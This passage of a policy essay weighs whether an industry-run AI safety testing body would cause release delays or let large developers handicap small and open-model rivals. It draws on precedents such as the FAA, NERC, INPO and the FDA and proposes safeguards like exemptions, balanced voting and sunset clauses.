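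Sacks is probably wrong that routine testing would take years, if the body has enough staff and a narrow set of tests. His argument about delay is stronger for disputed refusals, because a government review and a court appeal could add weeks or months. Even a 30-day wait would equal a ninth to a sixth of the lead he describes, though developers could keep working on their next model in the meantime.

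### Would large developers use it against small rivals?

They could do so by voting for tests that cost millions of dollars to run, an expense a large company can spread over far more customers. They could help write the tests and so learn earlier how to pass them. Or they could require developers to monitor models after release and be able to withdraw them. Sacks makes this argument in Benzinga, pointing out that a developer can do neither with an open model. Open models would fail under that requirement however safe they were.

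The four cases contain more evidence of leniency toward large companies than of attacks on small ones. FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own engineers. NERC's voters could obstruct the government, but they were mostly protecting the industry as a whole. The Joint Commission needs hospitals as customers. It reported refusing accreditation to only four hospitals in fiscal 2021, while 59 withdrew. The few refusals don't prove that it was too lenient, because it lets most accredited hospitals correct their problems.

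INPO has not kept the new reactor companies out, and several of them may still join. But Camacho reports that INPO developed around large conventional reactors, and an adviser to the startup Aalo Atomics says that adapting its model to smaller ones "brings questions that need careful consideration". If insurers come to expect INPO's approval, a small company may have to follow rules written for very different reactors, even if nobody intends that.

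Drug regulation gives Sacks better evidence. The economist Lacy Glenn Thomas found in a 1990 study that FDA rules had sharply reduced innovation at small American drug companies. The largest companies also became less productive in research, but higher sales from reduced competition more than made up for it. The FDA is a government regulator, so removing the industry from the board wouldn't necessarily protect small AI developers.

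The lack of clear attacks on rivals in the four cases is also only weakly reassuring. Most nuclear and electricity companies had regional monopolies when they set up their bodies, and hospitals compete mainly with others nearby. They gained little from damaging a company in another state, and an accident there could hurt them all. Frontier developers, however, compete for the same customers everywhere. Their position is more like that of the steel companies, which packed a safety body's vote against plastic conduit, a competing product.

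Several safeguards could help:

- **Exemptions for small developers.** Amodei supports these, along with rules that "leave room for open-weights models" (Kahn). The FDA similarly waives the fee for a small company's first drug application. But a small developer can still build a dangerous model, so it might be better to pay for its tests than to exempt it.
- **Balanced voting.** NERC divides voters into groups, such as generators and small customers, and gives the groups similar weight. An AI body could do the same for large developers, small developers and companies that use the models.
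- **An expiry date.** Joseph Hoefer suggests in the Washington Examiner that Congress give a compulsory body five years to show that it improves security without becoming a cartel for the largest laboratories. This would work only if Congress looked at the results before renewing it.
- **Published results.** The body could report waiting times and refusals separately for large, small and open-model developers. A gap wouldn't prove bias, but somebody outside the body could then retest the models.

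For open models, the body could test what people can do with the weights after removing the safeguards, and drop any requirement that the developer be able to withdraw the model. Some open models would still fail, because their users can remove safeguards that the developer of a closed model could keep in place. If the supervising agency's own testers found the same danger, it would be hard to call the refusal capture. If they found the open model no more dangerous than approved closed models already on sale, Sacks would have a good case that the refusal was capture.
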